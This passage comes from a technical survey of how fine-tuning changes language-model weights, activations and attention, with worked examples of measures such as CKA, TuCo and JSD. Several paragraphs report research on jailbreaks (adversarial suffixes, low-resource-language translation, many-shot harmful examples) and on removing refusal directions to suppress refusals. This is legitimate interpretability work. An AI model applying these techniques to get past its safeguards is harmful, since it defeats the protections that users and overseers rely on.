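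This exception is a heavy distillation, in which DeepSeek trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on reasoning produced by its 671-billion-parameter R1. Without the diagonal part of the update, the model often reconsidered its answer repeatedly without finishing. It wrote "Wait" an average of 171.7 times per answer, up from 46.4. Two later RL stages that started from this model did not depend on the diagonal part of their own updates.

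The gain cannot be divided between the other parts either. Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT scored 9.5 with only the off-diagonal part and 9.7 with only the outside part, both well below the base model's 21.2, but it scored 56.1 with the two together.

The conclusion applies only to mathematical reasoning, because that is what the benchmarks test. Qi and colleagues excluded a web-research agent because it was unsuitable for these tests, and the Mistral chat model they included scored only 5.7 after SFT. The results provide little evidence about which part of an update makes a model follow instructions or decline requests.

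### Do SFT and RL move the weights in the same direction?

A shared frame also lets researchers compare updates from separate runs on the same base model. In most such pairs, Qi and colleagues found cosines of 0.003 to 0.146 between the off-diagonal parts of the updates, small but above chance. When RL followed SFT in one pipeline, the cosine between the two updates' off-diagonal parts stayed below 0.008. It was significantly negative in six of 12 cases, which suggests that RL partly reversed the SFT update.

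Two versions of Qwen3-14B look like the controlled test that the studies of weight size lacked. One was trained by SFT and the other by RL, with matched data and compute. They had a cosine of 0.98 and almost identical relative weight changes of 0.084 and 0.0825. Qi and colleagues take this as evidence that the training method hardly affects the direction of the update when data and compute are matched.

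The two deltas would look nearly identical if both runs had started from a different checkpoint than the one subtracted, because they would then contain the same large difference. This explanation would need to be ruled out first. The RL run's relative change is also suspiciously large, since it was 0.001 to 0.005 in the four other runs that applied RL for mathematics directly to a base model.

### Scaling and matching rotations

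He and Cao (2025), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, which they revised in January 2026, describe the whole fine-tuned matrix instead of the delta. Their approximation is

W₁ ≈ (U₀Q)(αΣ₀)(V₀Q)ᵀ

where α multiplies all the singular values by roughly the same factor and Q rotates the input and output directions in the same way. Their main examples are two models derived from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, its instruction-tuned version and the DeepSeek distillation that was the exception for Qi and colleagues. In the distilled model, as in the other reasoning models they examined, the attention output matrix W_O had a larger scale factor than the other matrices.

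One experiment tested the scaling by replacing each fine-tuned matrix's singular values with the base model's, multiplied by a chosen factor. The instruction-tuned model's accuracy went from 85.1% to 85.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and fell from 65.5% to 61.7% on the harder MATH-500. The distilled model improved from 32.7% to 41.5% on MATH-500, although a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer penalised long reasoning. Using singular values from another model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, reduced accuracy to zero.

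This is consistent with the 20-point loss that Qi and colleagues found in the same distilled model. He and Cao kept a common scale factor, whereas removing the diagonal part also removes any common scaling. Such scaling can matter. If training multiplies both W_Q and W_K by 1.08, the attention scores before the softmax grow by about 17%, which makes the attention rows more peaked.

Rotation also makes the diagonal part harder to interpret. Turning both sets of directions in the earlier W₀ by 45 degrees leaves the strengths at 4 and 2, but puts half of the update's squared norm on the diagonal. In this two-direction case, a rotation by θ puts a share sin²θ on the diagonal, or about 1% at 6 degrees. A small diagonal part therefore mostly reflects changes in strength only if the directions have barely turned.

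He and Cao then tested the rotation by keeping the fine-tuned input directions in the attention matrices but restoring the base model's output directions, so that the two no longer matched. Accuracy fell to zero on all four benchmarks. When they gave the output directions the same rotation as the input directions, the instruction-tuned model recovered to 84.5% on GSM8K. They conclude that the shared rotation encodes the core of what the models learned in training.

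The collapse is weaker evidence than it looks, because breaking the match between input and output directions damages a matrix whether or not it has learned anything in training. Suppose a matrix has two directions with strengths of 2.01 and 2.00. Turning both the input and output directions by 45 degrees changes the matrix by only 0.35% in relative norm, while turning just one side by the same angle changes it by 77%.

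Matching rotations may also be a general feature of small updates. For two directions i and j, perturbation theory gives, to first order,

shared rotation ≈ (Pᵢⱼ + Pⱼᵢ) / 2(σⱼ − σᵢ)

difference between the two sides ≈ (Pᵢⱼ − Pⱼᵢ) / (σᵢ + σⱼ).

When the strengths are 2.01 and 2.00, the first formula divides by 0.02 and the second by 4.01, so the shared rotation will usually be far larger. He and Cao's comparison model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, which differs from the base model in its pretraining data. A random update of the same norm would be a better control because it would show how much matching occurs without learning.

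### New directions from LoRA

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) can add directions unlike any in the base matrix. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024; presented at NeurIPS 2025) calls these intruder dimensions. A singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder dimension if its cosine with every singular vector of the base matrix is below a chosen threshold.

An intruder can lie within the base frame. For example, in 4,096 dimensions, a vector that mixes all the base directions equally has a cosine of only 1/64 with each. In a square matrix, such a vector would appear mainly in the off-diagonal part of the GRRR split.

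In Llama 2 7B models fine-tuned on code or mathematics, Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruders among the ten strongest directions for adapters up to 256 wide. Full fine-tuning and a mathematics adapter 2,048 wide produced almost none. When they fixed the adapter's scale setting at 8 instead of twice the width, even very wide adapters had intruders.

They linked intruders to forgetting, measured as higher loss on text similar to the pretraining data. In one mathematics model with an adapter 256 wide, they reduced the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its original strength. This removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening base directions of similar strength made forgetting worse.

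Even so, LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning when a model was trained on a single task. It forgot more at high learning rates, which produced many intruders, and when a model learned six tasks in sequence. These experiments used models from 2019 to 2023. The result for wide adapters shows that LoRA does not always produce intruders.

### Are updates concentrated in a few directions?

In *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured 13 pairs of models, each pair consisting of a model before and after training. Alongside SFT and RL, they studied on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and a teacher model supplies target probabilities for every token. The table shows the runs that started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. DeepScaleR and JustRL are RL-trained models that also served as teachers. The last two columns give medians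 over the matrices.

| Training | ρ | Stable rank of ΔW | Squared norm in the 16 strongest directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, DeepScaleR comparison | 0.83% | 46.5 | 15.3% |
| RL, DeepScaleR | 0.07% | 16.1 | 19.6% |
| On-policy distillation, DeepScaleR teacher | 0.05% | 9.2 | 28.7% |
| SFT, JustRL comparison | 0.72% | 27.6 | 18.5% |
| RL, JustRL | 0.50% | 12.4 | 26.9% |
| On-policy distillation, JustRL teacher | 0.12% | 7.1 | 42.9% |

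For comparison, a 1,536 by 1,536 matrix of random numbers (1,536 is this model's d_model) has a stable rank of about 384 and about 4% of its squared norm in its 16 strongest directions. All these updates are far more concentrated than the random matrix, but each still has more than half of its squared norm outside its 16 strongest directions.

Like SFT, on-policy distillation gives the model detailed feedback on every token, but its updates are small and concentrated. This supports the earlier suggestion that training on a model's own text keeps the change small.

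The size of an update partly explains its stable rank. In the 29 transitions that Qi and colleagues studied, the 17 updates with a relative weight change below 0.01 had stable ranks of 6.6 to 89, and the eight above 0.07 had stable ranks of 82 to 382. One of the small, concentrated updates came from SFT. But size cannot be the only factor, because the JustRL model changed nearly as much as its SFT counterpart, yet its update had less than half the stable rank.

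*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding only the strongest direction of each RL update to the base model recovered over 99% of the reasoning gains. SFT and ordinary distillation needed many more directions.

Their measure overstates the recovery because it divides the reduced model's accuracy by the fully trained model's accuracy without accounting for the base model's accuracy. If RL raises accuracy from 60% to 80% and the reduced model reaches 79%, the ratio is 98.8%, but the reduced model has recovered 95% of the gain. Before RL, the base model would score 75% on this measure.

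Cai and colleagues also amplified the reduced update by rescaling its single direction to the norm of the full update. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) specifies the Frobenius norm for this step. In a matrix with a stable rank of 16, the strongest direction has a quarter of the full norm, so rescaling makes it four times as strong. Accuracy peaked at about 0.7 of the matched norm, or nearly three times the original strength in such a matrix. The experiment shows that one direction can produce most of the improvement when amplified, but it doesn't show that the other directions did nothing in the trained model.

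Yu and colleagues found a similar contrast using the strongest 1% of directions. When rescaled in the same way, these directions recovered the reasoning gains of on-policy distillation but not those of SFT. The SFT update was about 17 times larger, so rescaling forced a much larger change into a few directions, which may itself have damaged the model.

The most concentrated update comes from a study of chess. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to do part of its reasoning in internal vectors instead of words, then applied 150 steps of RL through LoRA. The share of legal moves rose from 48% to 61% on 100 positions, though a rerun on 1,000 positions gave 56.7%.

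The RL update had an average participation ratio of 2.5. In the matrix that changed most, the MLP down matrix of layer 19, one direction accounted for 89% of the squared norm. Since the participation ratio is never below the stable rank, this update is more concentrated on average than any of the 29 that Qi and colleagues measured. This is partly because the update used LoRA. Each adapter had rank 16, so the difference between the adapters before and after RL could have at most 32 directions, while a full update could have thousands.

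Kshirsagar also reports that 86.2% of the update's squared norm fell in the MLP. Matrix size explains most of that share, because the MLP holds about 81% of the entries he compared. The gate matrices stand out more clearly, with 56.5% of the squared norm but only 27% of the entries. These results come from a single training run on one model, so it is unclear whether the pattern would hold with another seed or with full fine-tuning.

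## How far do internal representations move on the same prompts?

A weight delta affects some inputs more than others. For example, delta B has a relative weight change of about 0.089 when applied to the earlier base matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). It moves the output for the input (1, 1) by 10% of its length but leaves the output for (1, −1) unchanged. To find out how much a fine-tune alters the processing of particular texts, researchers therefore have to run both models on those texts and compare the activations.

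### Running the comparison

1. Choose the prompts, ideally some that resemble the fine-tuning data and some that do not.
2. Convert each prompt into tokens once, and feed the same tokens to both models.
3. Record the residual stream after every layer in both models.
4. At each layer, compare the two models' vectors position by position.
5. Average the results over positions and prompts, keeping the layers separate.

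The result is a curve with one value per layer. Storing every vector is rarely practical. For 1,000 prompts of 256 tokens, a model with 40 layers and 4,096 coordinates per vector produces about 42 billion numbers, or 84 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. Most software therefore updates the averages as it goes and discards the vectors.

### Five measures

Let h be the base model's vector at one token and layer, and h′ the fine-tuned model's vector at the same place.

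| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | ⟨h, h′⟩ / (‖h‖‖h′‖), averaged over tokens |
| Relative Euclidean distance | ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖, averaged over tokens |
| Mean shift | ‖μ′ − μ‖, where μ and μ′ are the two models' average vectors |
| Representational similarity analysis (RSA) | Correlation between the two models' lists of similarities between pairs of tokens |
| Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) | ⟨K, K′⟩ / (‖K‖‖K′‖), where K = XXᵀ |

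RSA first computes the similarity, usually the cosine, between every pair of tokens within each model. It then takes the Pearson correlation between the two models' lists of similarities. The correlation is high when pairs of tokens that are similar in one model are also similar in the other.

For CKA, the rows of X are the base model's vectors after subtracting their average. K holds the dot product of every pair of these centred vectors, and K′ holds the same products for the fine-tuned model. CKA is the cosine between K and K′. SVCCA is another measure for comparing whole sets of activations, and researchers have also applied it to BERT.

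To see how the measures differ, suppose the base vectors of three tokens are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). The table shows four changes to them.

| Change | Cosine | Relative distance | Mean shift | RSA | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add (5, 5) to every vector | 0.18 | 6.38 | 7.07 | −1 | 1 |
| Turn every vector by 90 degrees | 0 | 1.41 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Double every vector | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
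| Triple the first coordinate | 0.96 | 1.14 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.85 |

CKA stays at 1 in the first row because centring removes any constant offset, yet such an offset can greatly change a model's behaviour. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) added one fixed vector to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at every token of a single layer. The share of harmless requests that the model refused rose from 0% to 100%. CKA between the original and altered activations at that layer would still be 1.

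Rotation matters for models with a common base because later layers still read features from their old directions. If fine-tuning rotated the residual stream by 90 degrees in the middle of the network and left the later layers unchanged, the model would probably stop working, but RSA and CKA at that point in the network would still be 1. Invariance to rotation makes these measures useful for comparing unrelated models, but it is a drawback when the models share a base.

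Cosine similarity does not measure changes in vector length. Doubling the length of the residual stream vector leaves the next block's output the same, because RMSNorm removes the extra length from the block's input. That output is then added to a vector twice as long, so it changes the stream's direction about half as much.

The mean shift is zero in the last three rows because the individual tokens' movements cancel out. It is also an absolute distance, so it tends to be larger where the vectors are longer. But it isolates a movement that all the tokens share, and researchers can examine the direction of that movement for clues about the training.

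Cosine similarity can also hide differences between two vectors that share a large component. If both vectors have one coordinate equal to 10, and their remaining parts have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, their cosine similarity is 100/101 ≈ 0.990. Their relative distance is also low, at √2/√101 ≈ 0.14. This problem is milder than the one caused by massive activations at the first token, but it can affect every token.

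If the large coordinate is the same for all tokens, subtracting the base model's average vector from both models' vectors removes it, and the cosine of the remaining parts is 0. Subtracting each model's own average would also remove any constant offset added by fine-tuning. For two models with a common base, most of these cases are covered by relative distance, mean shift, and cosine similarity after subtracting the base average. RSA and CKA also measure how the tokens are arranged relative to one another, but CKA is biased in small samples, which makes the size of a change harder to judge.

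### Later layers inherit earlier drift

Representation drift, the difference between the two models' activations, usually grows with depth. Each layer adds its output to a stream that already contains the drift from earlier layers, so drift can be larger in later layers even if fine-tuning did not change those layers more.

Write F for everything that a base layer adds to the stream and F′ for what the fine-tuned layer adds. If d is the drift before the layer, the drift after it is

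d + [F′(h′) − F(h′)] + [F(h′) − F(h)].

The first bracket is the effect of the layer's new weights on a fixed input. The second is the old layer's response to the change in its input, and it can be large even if fine-tuning did not change the layer's weights.

In a simplified example, the base vector is (100, 0) at every depth, and fine-tuning changes only the first layer, which now adds (0, 1). In both models, each of the next 20 layers increases the second coordinate by 10%. That coordinate stays at 0 in the base model but grows from 1 to 1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7 in the fine-tuned model. The relative distance therefore rises from 1% to 6.7%, even though those 20 layers have identical weights in both models.

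Relative distance can also rise when the drift stays the same. Sun and colleagues found that a late block in Llama 2 7B cancels the massive activations that arise in early blocks. If a vector has one coordinate of 1,000 and 4,095 coordinates of 1, a drift of length 10 gives a relative distance of 1.0%. Once a late block has reduced the large coordinate to 1, the same drift gives 15.6%. An average relative distance that includes the first token can therefore rise sharply in the last layers even if their weights haven't changed.

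### Feeding both versions of a layer the same input

One remedy is to measure only the first bracket, as *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) does. *TuCo* runs the fine-tuned model on a prompt, saves the residual stream before each layer, and feeds each saved input to the matching layer of the base model. The base layer's output is the pre-training component (PTC), and the fine-tuned layer's output minus the base layer's output is the fine-tuning component (FTC). Adding PTC and FTC to the stream reproduces the fine-tuned model exactly, so the method requires no assumptions about how fine-tuning works. It takes about as much compute as two ordinary passes.

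Their summary measure, Tuning Contribution (TuCo), adds up each component over all layers at the last token of the prompt:

TuCo = ‖ΣFTC‖₁ / (‖ΣPTC‖₁ + ‖ΣFTC‖₁)

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. If the fine-tuning components add up to (1, −1) and the pre-training components to (10, 8), TuCo is 2/(18 + 2) = 0.1.

Nuti and colleagues motivate the measure with a bound on the difference between the two models' final states:

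‖h′ − h‖₁ ≤ L · M · (1 + λ)ᴸ · β/(1 − β)

Here L is the number of layers, M is an upper limit on the size of PTC, and λ limits how much a base layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. β is calculated like TuCo, but over all tokens, and is the highest value reached at any depth. The bound implies that the final states are the same if β is zero, but it is very loose for larger values. With 32 layers and λ = 0.5, the factor (1 + λ)ᴸ is about 430,000. TuCo uses the sums after the last layer instead of the highest value at any depth, so that the shares of fine-tuning and pre-training add up to 1. The bound therefore does not directly apply to TuCo.

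TuCo has two limitations as a measure of total effect. In the 20-layer example, it would count only the original 1 as fine-tuning and the other 5.7 as pre-training, even though all of it depends on the change to the first layer. TuCo also adds the components before taking the norm, so a change that one layer introduces and another removes cancels out. Reporting ‖FTC‖ relative to ‖PTC‖ for each layer is better for locating the changes.

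#### Does the fine-tuning component control behaviour?

Nuti and colleagues tested this by multiplying FTC by a factor α between 0.75 and 1.25 at every layer. They used nine open models with up to 13 billion parameters, including Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral. For 23 sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about personality and opinions, they chose α on part of the questions and tested it on the rest. Agreement rose by an average of 1.6% to 5.2%, depending on the model, when they chose α to raise it, and fell by 2.8% to 25.2% when they chose α to lower it.

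In the same way, they improved accuracy on 71% of the subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The average gains were 1.0% to 2.7%. The fine-tuning component therefore affects the models' answers, but testing an α close to 1 reveals little about the effect of removing the component entirely.

#### Which prompts give a high TuCo?

As a check, Nuti and colleagues compared TuCo on conversations between a person and an assistant with TuCo on 97-token excerpts from web pages. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random conversation has a higher TuCo than a random web excerpt, with 0.5 being chance. The AUC was at least 0.89 for eight of the nine models and 0.63 for Zephyr Gemma. This fits the expectation that fine-tuning for chat mostly affects chat. But TuCo uses only the last token, and the web excerpts end at arbitrary points, so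 some of the difference may come from the kind of token at the end.

They also looked at jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. TuCo fell when they added an adversarial string to a harmful request or translated the request into Swahili or Malayalam, and it generally fell as they added more examples of harmful answers to the prompt. In Llama 2 13B, TuCo was higher for languages with a larger share of web text. It was highest for English, followed by Japanese and Hungarian, and lowest for Swahili and Malayalam. In Gemma 7B, however, Japanese prompts usually had lower TuCo than Swahili and Malayalam prompts (AUC 0.12).

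TuCo also tended to be lower when a jailbreak succeeded, with an AUC of at least 0.83 in four of six models. Nuti and colleagues interpret this as evidence that jailbreaks work by weakening the effect of fine-tuning. However, the test mixes prompts with and without adversarial strings, so it does not fully separate an attack's success from its presence. In Llama 2 7B, plain prompts produced few harmful answers, and TuCo perfectly distinguished attacked prompts from plain ones. A stronger test would compare successful and failed attacks of the same kind.

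Comparing only the two models' final states can give the opposite trend from TuCo. Nuti and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B prompts with a growing number of example refusals, followed by a harmless question. The difference between the final states initially shrank, because the examples soon led the model to refuse anyway. TuCo rose over the same prompts because the two models' layers responded less alike to the same inputs.

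### Which layers drift most?

The finding that drift concentrates in the upper layers predates current chat models. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, studied a 12-layer version of BERT, a Google model that encodes text for tasks such as classification. They fine-tuned it separately for three tasks:

- MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another.
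- SQuAD, which asks the model to find the answer to a question in a passage.
- Dependency parsing, which asks for the grammatical links between words.

The researchers used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare each fine-tuned model with its base on 5,000 random tokens, which form about 12.5 million pairs. They repeated the pre-training three times and averaged the results to reduce the effect of chance.

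On Wikipedia sentences, the depth of the change depended on the task. The MNLI model changed least, and its second-to-last layer still had an RSA of 0.84 with the base. The SQuAD model stayed close to the base through layer 7 and then diverged sharply. The parsing model diverged as early as layers 4 and 5.

Accumulation could produce much of this pattern, but Merchant and colleagues also ran a test that it does not affect. They fine-tuned with more and more of the lower layers frozen. Performance on MNLI did not drop much until they froze the last two layers as well. Performance on SQuAD dropped when three or fewer layers could change, and parsing performance dropped with fewer layers frozen. Changing only the top layers is therefore enough for MNLI, but ordinary fine-tuning can update every layer and may still change the lower ones.

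Drift was also smaller on text unlike the fine-tuning data. On text like that data, the MNLI and SQuAD models differed considerably from the base model in the upper layers, but on Wikipedia sentences they stayed much closer to it. The fine-tuning data came in pairs, such as a question with a passage, while the Wikipedia text came in single sentences. So the researchers repeated the comparison with only the first sentence or question of each pair, and found similar trends.

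Representations can drift a long way without losing much information. Merchant and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict eight kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from the frozen activations. Fine-tuning lowered the classifiers' scores by at most 2.9 points, while replacing BERT with a randomly initialised network lowered them by 6 to 41 points. Zhou and Srikumar (2021) offer a geometric explanation in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*. They found that fine-tuning pushed groups of examples with different labels further apart but largely kept the groups' relative positions.

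#### The profile in recent models

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, looked for the same pattern in OLMo 2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters and in Mistral 7B. They chose these families because both have a published version trained with SFT but no later preference training or RL. The texts came from seven benchmarks, including school mathematics, code, conversation and Wikipedia articles.

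CKA, cosine similarity and mean shift were computed on up to 1,000 texts per benchmark, using the average of each text's token vectors. In OLMo 2 32B, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to about layer 56 of 64, then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. The mean shift stayed below 1 in most layers and rose to over 12 in the last five.

Several features of these measurements exaggerate or obscure the change at the end:

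- The mean shift is an absolute distance. Zhao and colleagues also found that the largest singular value of the matrix of activations rises steeply over roughly the last fifth of the layers, in base and SFT models alike. Much of the rise in mean shift could simply reflect this growth in scale.
- Averaging over tokens hides movements that cancel. If 256 tokens drift by the same distance in unrelated directions, their average drifts by only a sixteenth of that distance. A movement shared by all the tokens keeps its full size.
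- The averages include the first token. If it has massive activations that disappear near the end, they could hide drift in the middle layers and expose it in the last ones.

Weight changes provide evidence that does not depend on accumulation. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the models on another dataset and measured the change in the attention matrices. In OLMo 2 13B, the norm of the change was about 0.05 in the early layers and just over 0.10 in the last, so the late layers changed only about twice as much. In the same model, weight change had a correlation of −0.79 with cosine similarity. That correlation cannot rule out accumulation, because any two quantities that change steadily with depth will be strongly correlated.

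In both the older and newer studies, representations stay close to the base model's in the early layers and move away most in the last ones. This holds for a 12-layer model that encodes text and for generative models with up to 64 layers. The studies differ in how far down the change reaches, and the parsing result shows that this depends partly on the task. An RSA of 0.84 and a CKA of 0.94 are not on the same scale, so we can't use them to tell whether BERT or OLMo 2 changed more. Neither study fed both versions of each layer the same input, so we don't know how much of the change in later layers is inherited from earlier ones.

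#### Is the top of the network the best place to train?

Zhao and colleagues also divided each model into five blocks and trained LoRA adapters in only some of the blocks. They tested the resulting models on GSM8K and other benchmarks.

OLMo 2 7B scored 37.5% with adapters in only the second of the five blocks, compared with 28% with adapters in every layer. Training only the last block gave poor results. OLMo 2 1B, for instance, scored 13.5% with this method and 19% with adapters in every layer.

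These results suggest that the layers with the most drift are not the best ones to train. However, the best of several block choices will tend to beat a single baseline by chance. Also, the 32-billion-parameter model's best score was 32%, lower than the 7-billion-parameter model's best, which suggests that something in the training or testing lowered its score.

Limiting changes to the weights can also reduce drift. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) penalizes changes among the 768 strongest directions of each base matrix (the top-left block of the matrix P in the GRRR split) and reports that this keeps activations closer to the base model's than ordinary SFT does. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 54.1 on six benchmarks outside mathematics before training on mathematics, 52.7 after ordinary SFT and 53.4 after SFT with the penalty. The penalty also limits the size of the update,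 so the benefit may not come specifically from preventing rotation.

### Which directions survive?

Average drift does not show whether fine-tuning has altered a particular feature, so Du and colleagues compared individual directions in Llama 3.1 8B, in Meta's Instruct version and in a separate SFT model trained from the same base.

The researchers computed a truthfulness direction for each model by averaging its activations on true statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and subtracting the average on false ones. The directions from the three models had high cosine similarity. On six sets of statements, the base model's direction classified the Instruct model's activations with 81% to 99% accuracy, always within four percentage points of the Instruct model's own direction. Adding or subtracting the base direction also switched the Instruct model's answers between "TRUE" and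 "FALSE" about as effectively as using the Instruct model's own direction.

By contrast, the base model's refusal direction had a very low cosine similarity with those of the two fine-tuned models. This direction is the average representation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. The table shows the effect of removing or adding each direction in the Instruct model, which Du and colleagues tested on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

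| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct model | 1% | 100% |
| SFT model | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training preserves the truthfulness direction and changes the refusal direction. The second conclusion is less secure, because the base model's refusal direction still worked in one of the two fine-tuned models. Adding it raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59% in the base model and from 1% to 85% in the SFT model. The removal test is less informative, because even in the base model, removing the direction only reduced refusals of harmful requests from 21% to 17%.

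Two models from other families also gave mixed results. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the base direction lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests only from 98% to 87%. In Qwen1.5 0.5B, it lowered the rate from 85% to 13%, although Du and colleagues describe the transfer as unsuccessful there too.

Du and colleagues showed that the relation between two models can be one-sided. They ran a model on a false statement and replaced the activation at one token with the activation from a matching true statement. If the model's answer moved towards "TRUE", that activation carried the relevant knowledge. Activations from the base model almost always produced this shift in the fine-tuned models, but activations from the fine-tuned models often failed to produce it in the base model. Cosine similarity and CKA give the same value in both directions, so they cannot detect this asymmetry.

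### Prompts, token positions and chat templates

Measured drift depends on the texts used as well as the two models being compared. Merchant and colleagues would have found less drift if they had tested only on Wikipedia, and more if they had tested only on the fine-tuning tasks. Reporting drift separately for each kind of text shows whether training changed the model generally or mainly on material like its training data.

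The choice of tokens can matter just as much. Suppose 95 of a prompt's 100 tokens have a cosine of 0.99 and the last five have a cosine of 0.2. The average is 0.95, but the value for the last token alone is 0.2. The last token suits studying the start of the answer, because the model uses that token's final vector to predict the next one. An average over the prompt better reflects how the model represents the text as a whole. Showing the spread of values, with the first token and any template markers listed separately, avoids having to choose one number.

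Chat templates are harder to deal with because they change the text. For the refusal directions, Du and colleagues used the official template with the fine-tuned Llama models and plain "User" and "Assistant" labels with the base. They also selected the most effective token position for each model: the fourth from the end in the base, the second from the end in the SFT model and the last in the Instruct model. These differences in text and position could partly explain the low cosine between the directions. For truthfulness, they used the last token of the same statements in all three models.

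The Qwen and Gemma results do not settle how much this matters. In both families, the direction came from the last token and the same layer in the base and fine-tuned models. The base template also used marker tokens similar to those in the official template. Yet the base direction transferred well for removing refusals in Qwen but not in Gemma.

Running both models with both formats would separate the two effects. For a word in the user's message that appears in both formats,

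h′(chat) − h(plain) = [h′(chat) − h(chat)] + [h(chat) − h(plain)].

The first bracket is the effect of training when both models receive the chat template. The second is the effect of the template on the base model alone. If the second is large, comparing a fine-tuned model with the template to a base model without it will overstate or disguise what training changed. Even when both models receive the template, the base model may respond oddly to markers that were rare in its training data, so repeating the comparison with plain text in both models is a useful check.

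## How is a change in attention measured, and where does it appear?

An attention row is narrower in scope than the residual stream because it shows only how one head divides its attention among the tokens it can read. Because each row is a probability distribution, researchers compare the two models' rows with measures designed for distributions.

### Comparing two rows

Let P be the base model's row for one head and token, and Q the fine-tuned model's row for the same head and token. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

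KL(P‖Q) = Σⱼ Pⱼ ln(Pⱼ/Qⱼ)

where j runs over the tokens the head can attend to. It is zero when the rows are identical, but otherwise its value depends on which model comes first. If P is (0.5, 0.5) and Q is (0.99, 0.01), KL(P‖Q) is 1.61 and KL(Q‖P) is 0.64. The symmetrised KL divergence is the average of the two, or 1.13. None of these has an upper limit. If fine-tuning moves nearly all of a head's attention away from a token, Qⱼ approaches zero and KL(P‖Q) can become arbitrarily large.

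The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), used earlier for output distributions, compares each row with the average of the two, M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Every entry of M is at least half the matching entry in both P and Q, so no ratio inside the logarithm can exceed 2. JSD is therefore at most ln 2, or about 0.693 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) prefers JSD to KL because JSD is symmetric and bounded, and is numerically stable when the distributions barely overlap.

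Suppose fine-tuning changes a row from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.8). The average is (0.5, 0.5), and

KL(P‖M) = 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.193.

KL(Q‖M) has the same value, so JSD is 0.193. The symmetrised KL divergence of the same two rows is 0.6 ln 4, or about 0.832. Symmetrised KL is roughly four times the JSD for small changes, and the ratio can grow without bound for large ones.

To get one attention divergence for a layer with H heads, researchers average over the W tokens of each prompt, then over heads and over N prompts:

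(1/N) Σ_prompts (1/H) Σ_heads (1/W) Σ_tokens JSD(base row, fine-tuned row)

In a model whose tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, the first row of the attention matrix is always (1), so it adds nothing to the measured change. In a ten-token prompt, including that row makes the average change a tenth lower than the average over the other nine rows.

### What attention sinks do to the measure

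Suppose the head in the example also has an attention sink that receives 90% of its attention in both models. The rows become (0.9, 0.08, 0.02) and (0.9, 0.02, 0.08), and JSD falls from 0.193 to 0.019, although the relative weights on the other two tokens change exactly as before. In general, if a sink receives the same share s in both models, JSD is (1 − s) times the JSD for the remaining tokens, with their weights rescaled to sum to 1.

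For many pairs of models, it is realistic to assume that both put an equal share of attention on the sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) compared base models with their chat versions and found that instruction tuning had an insignificant effect on the sink.

Dropping the first token and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to one brings the value back to 0.193. But this also removes any change in the sink's own share, as the last row of the table shows.

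| Change in the row | JSD | Symmetrised KL | JSD without the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.8), no sink | 0.193 | 0.832 | – |
| (0.9, 0.08, 0.02) to (0.9, 0.02, 0.08) | 0.019 | 0.083 | 0.193 |
| (0.9, 0.08, 0.02) to (0.8, 0.16, 0.04) | 0.010 | 0.041 | 0 |

In the last row, the head has doubled its attention to everything except the sink. Such a change can affect the model's behaviour. *BOS Summary* (2026) describes several training-free methods that alter a model's behaviour by changing how much attention the first token receives.

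Rescaling also gives every row the same weight. A head that puts 99.9% of its attention on the sink can contribute a JSD of 0.193 after rescaling, although the JSD of its complete rows is only 0.0002. There may also be more than one sink to remove. *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* (2024) recorded sinks in Llama 2 7B Chat on 17 datasets, most often at the first token but also at many later positions.

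It is safer to report the sink's share in each model alongside the JSD of the complete rows. One can also split JSD by token, because it is a sum in which token j contributes

½ Pⱼ ln(Pⱼ/Mⱼ) + ½ Qⱼ ln(Qⱼ/Mⱼ)

and no contribution is negative. In the second row of the table, the sink contributes zero and the other two tokens contribute about 0.0096 each.

### Averaging the heads first

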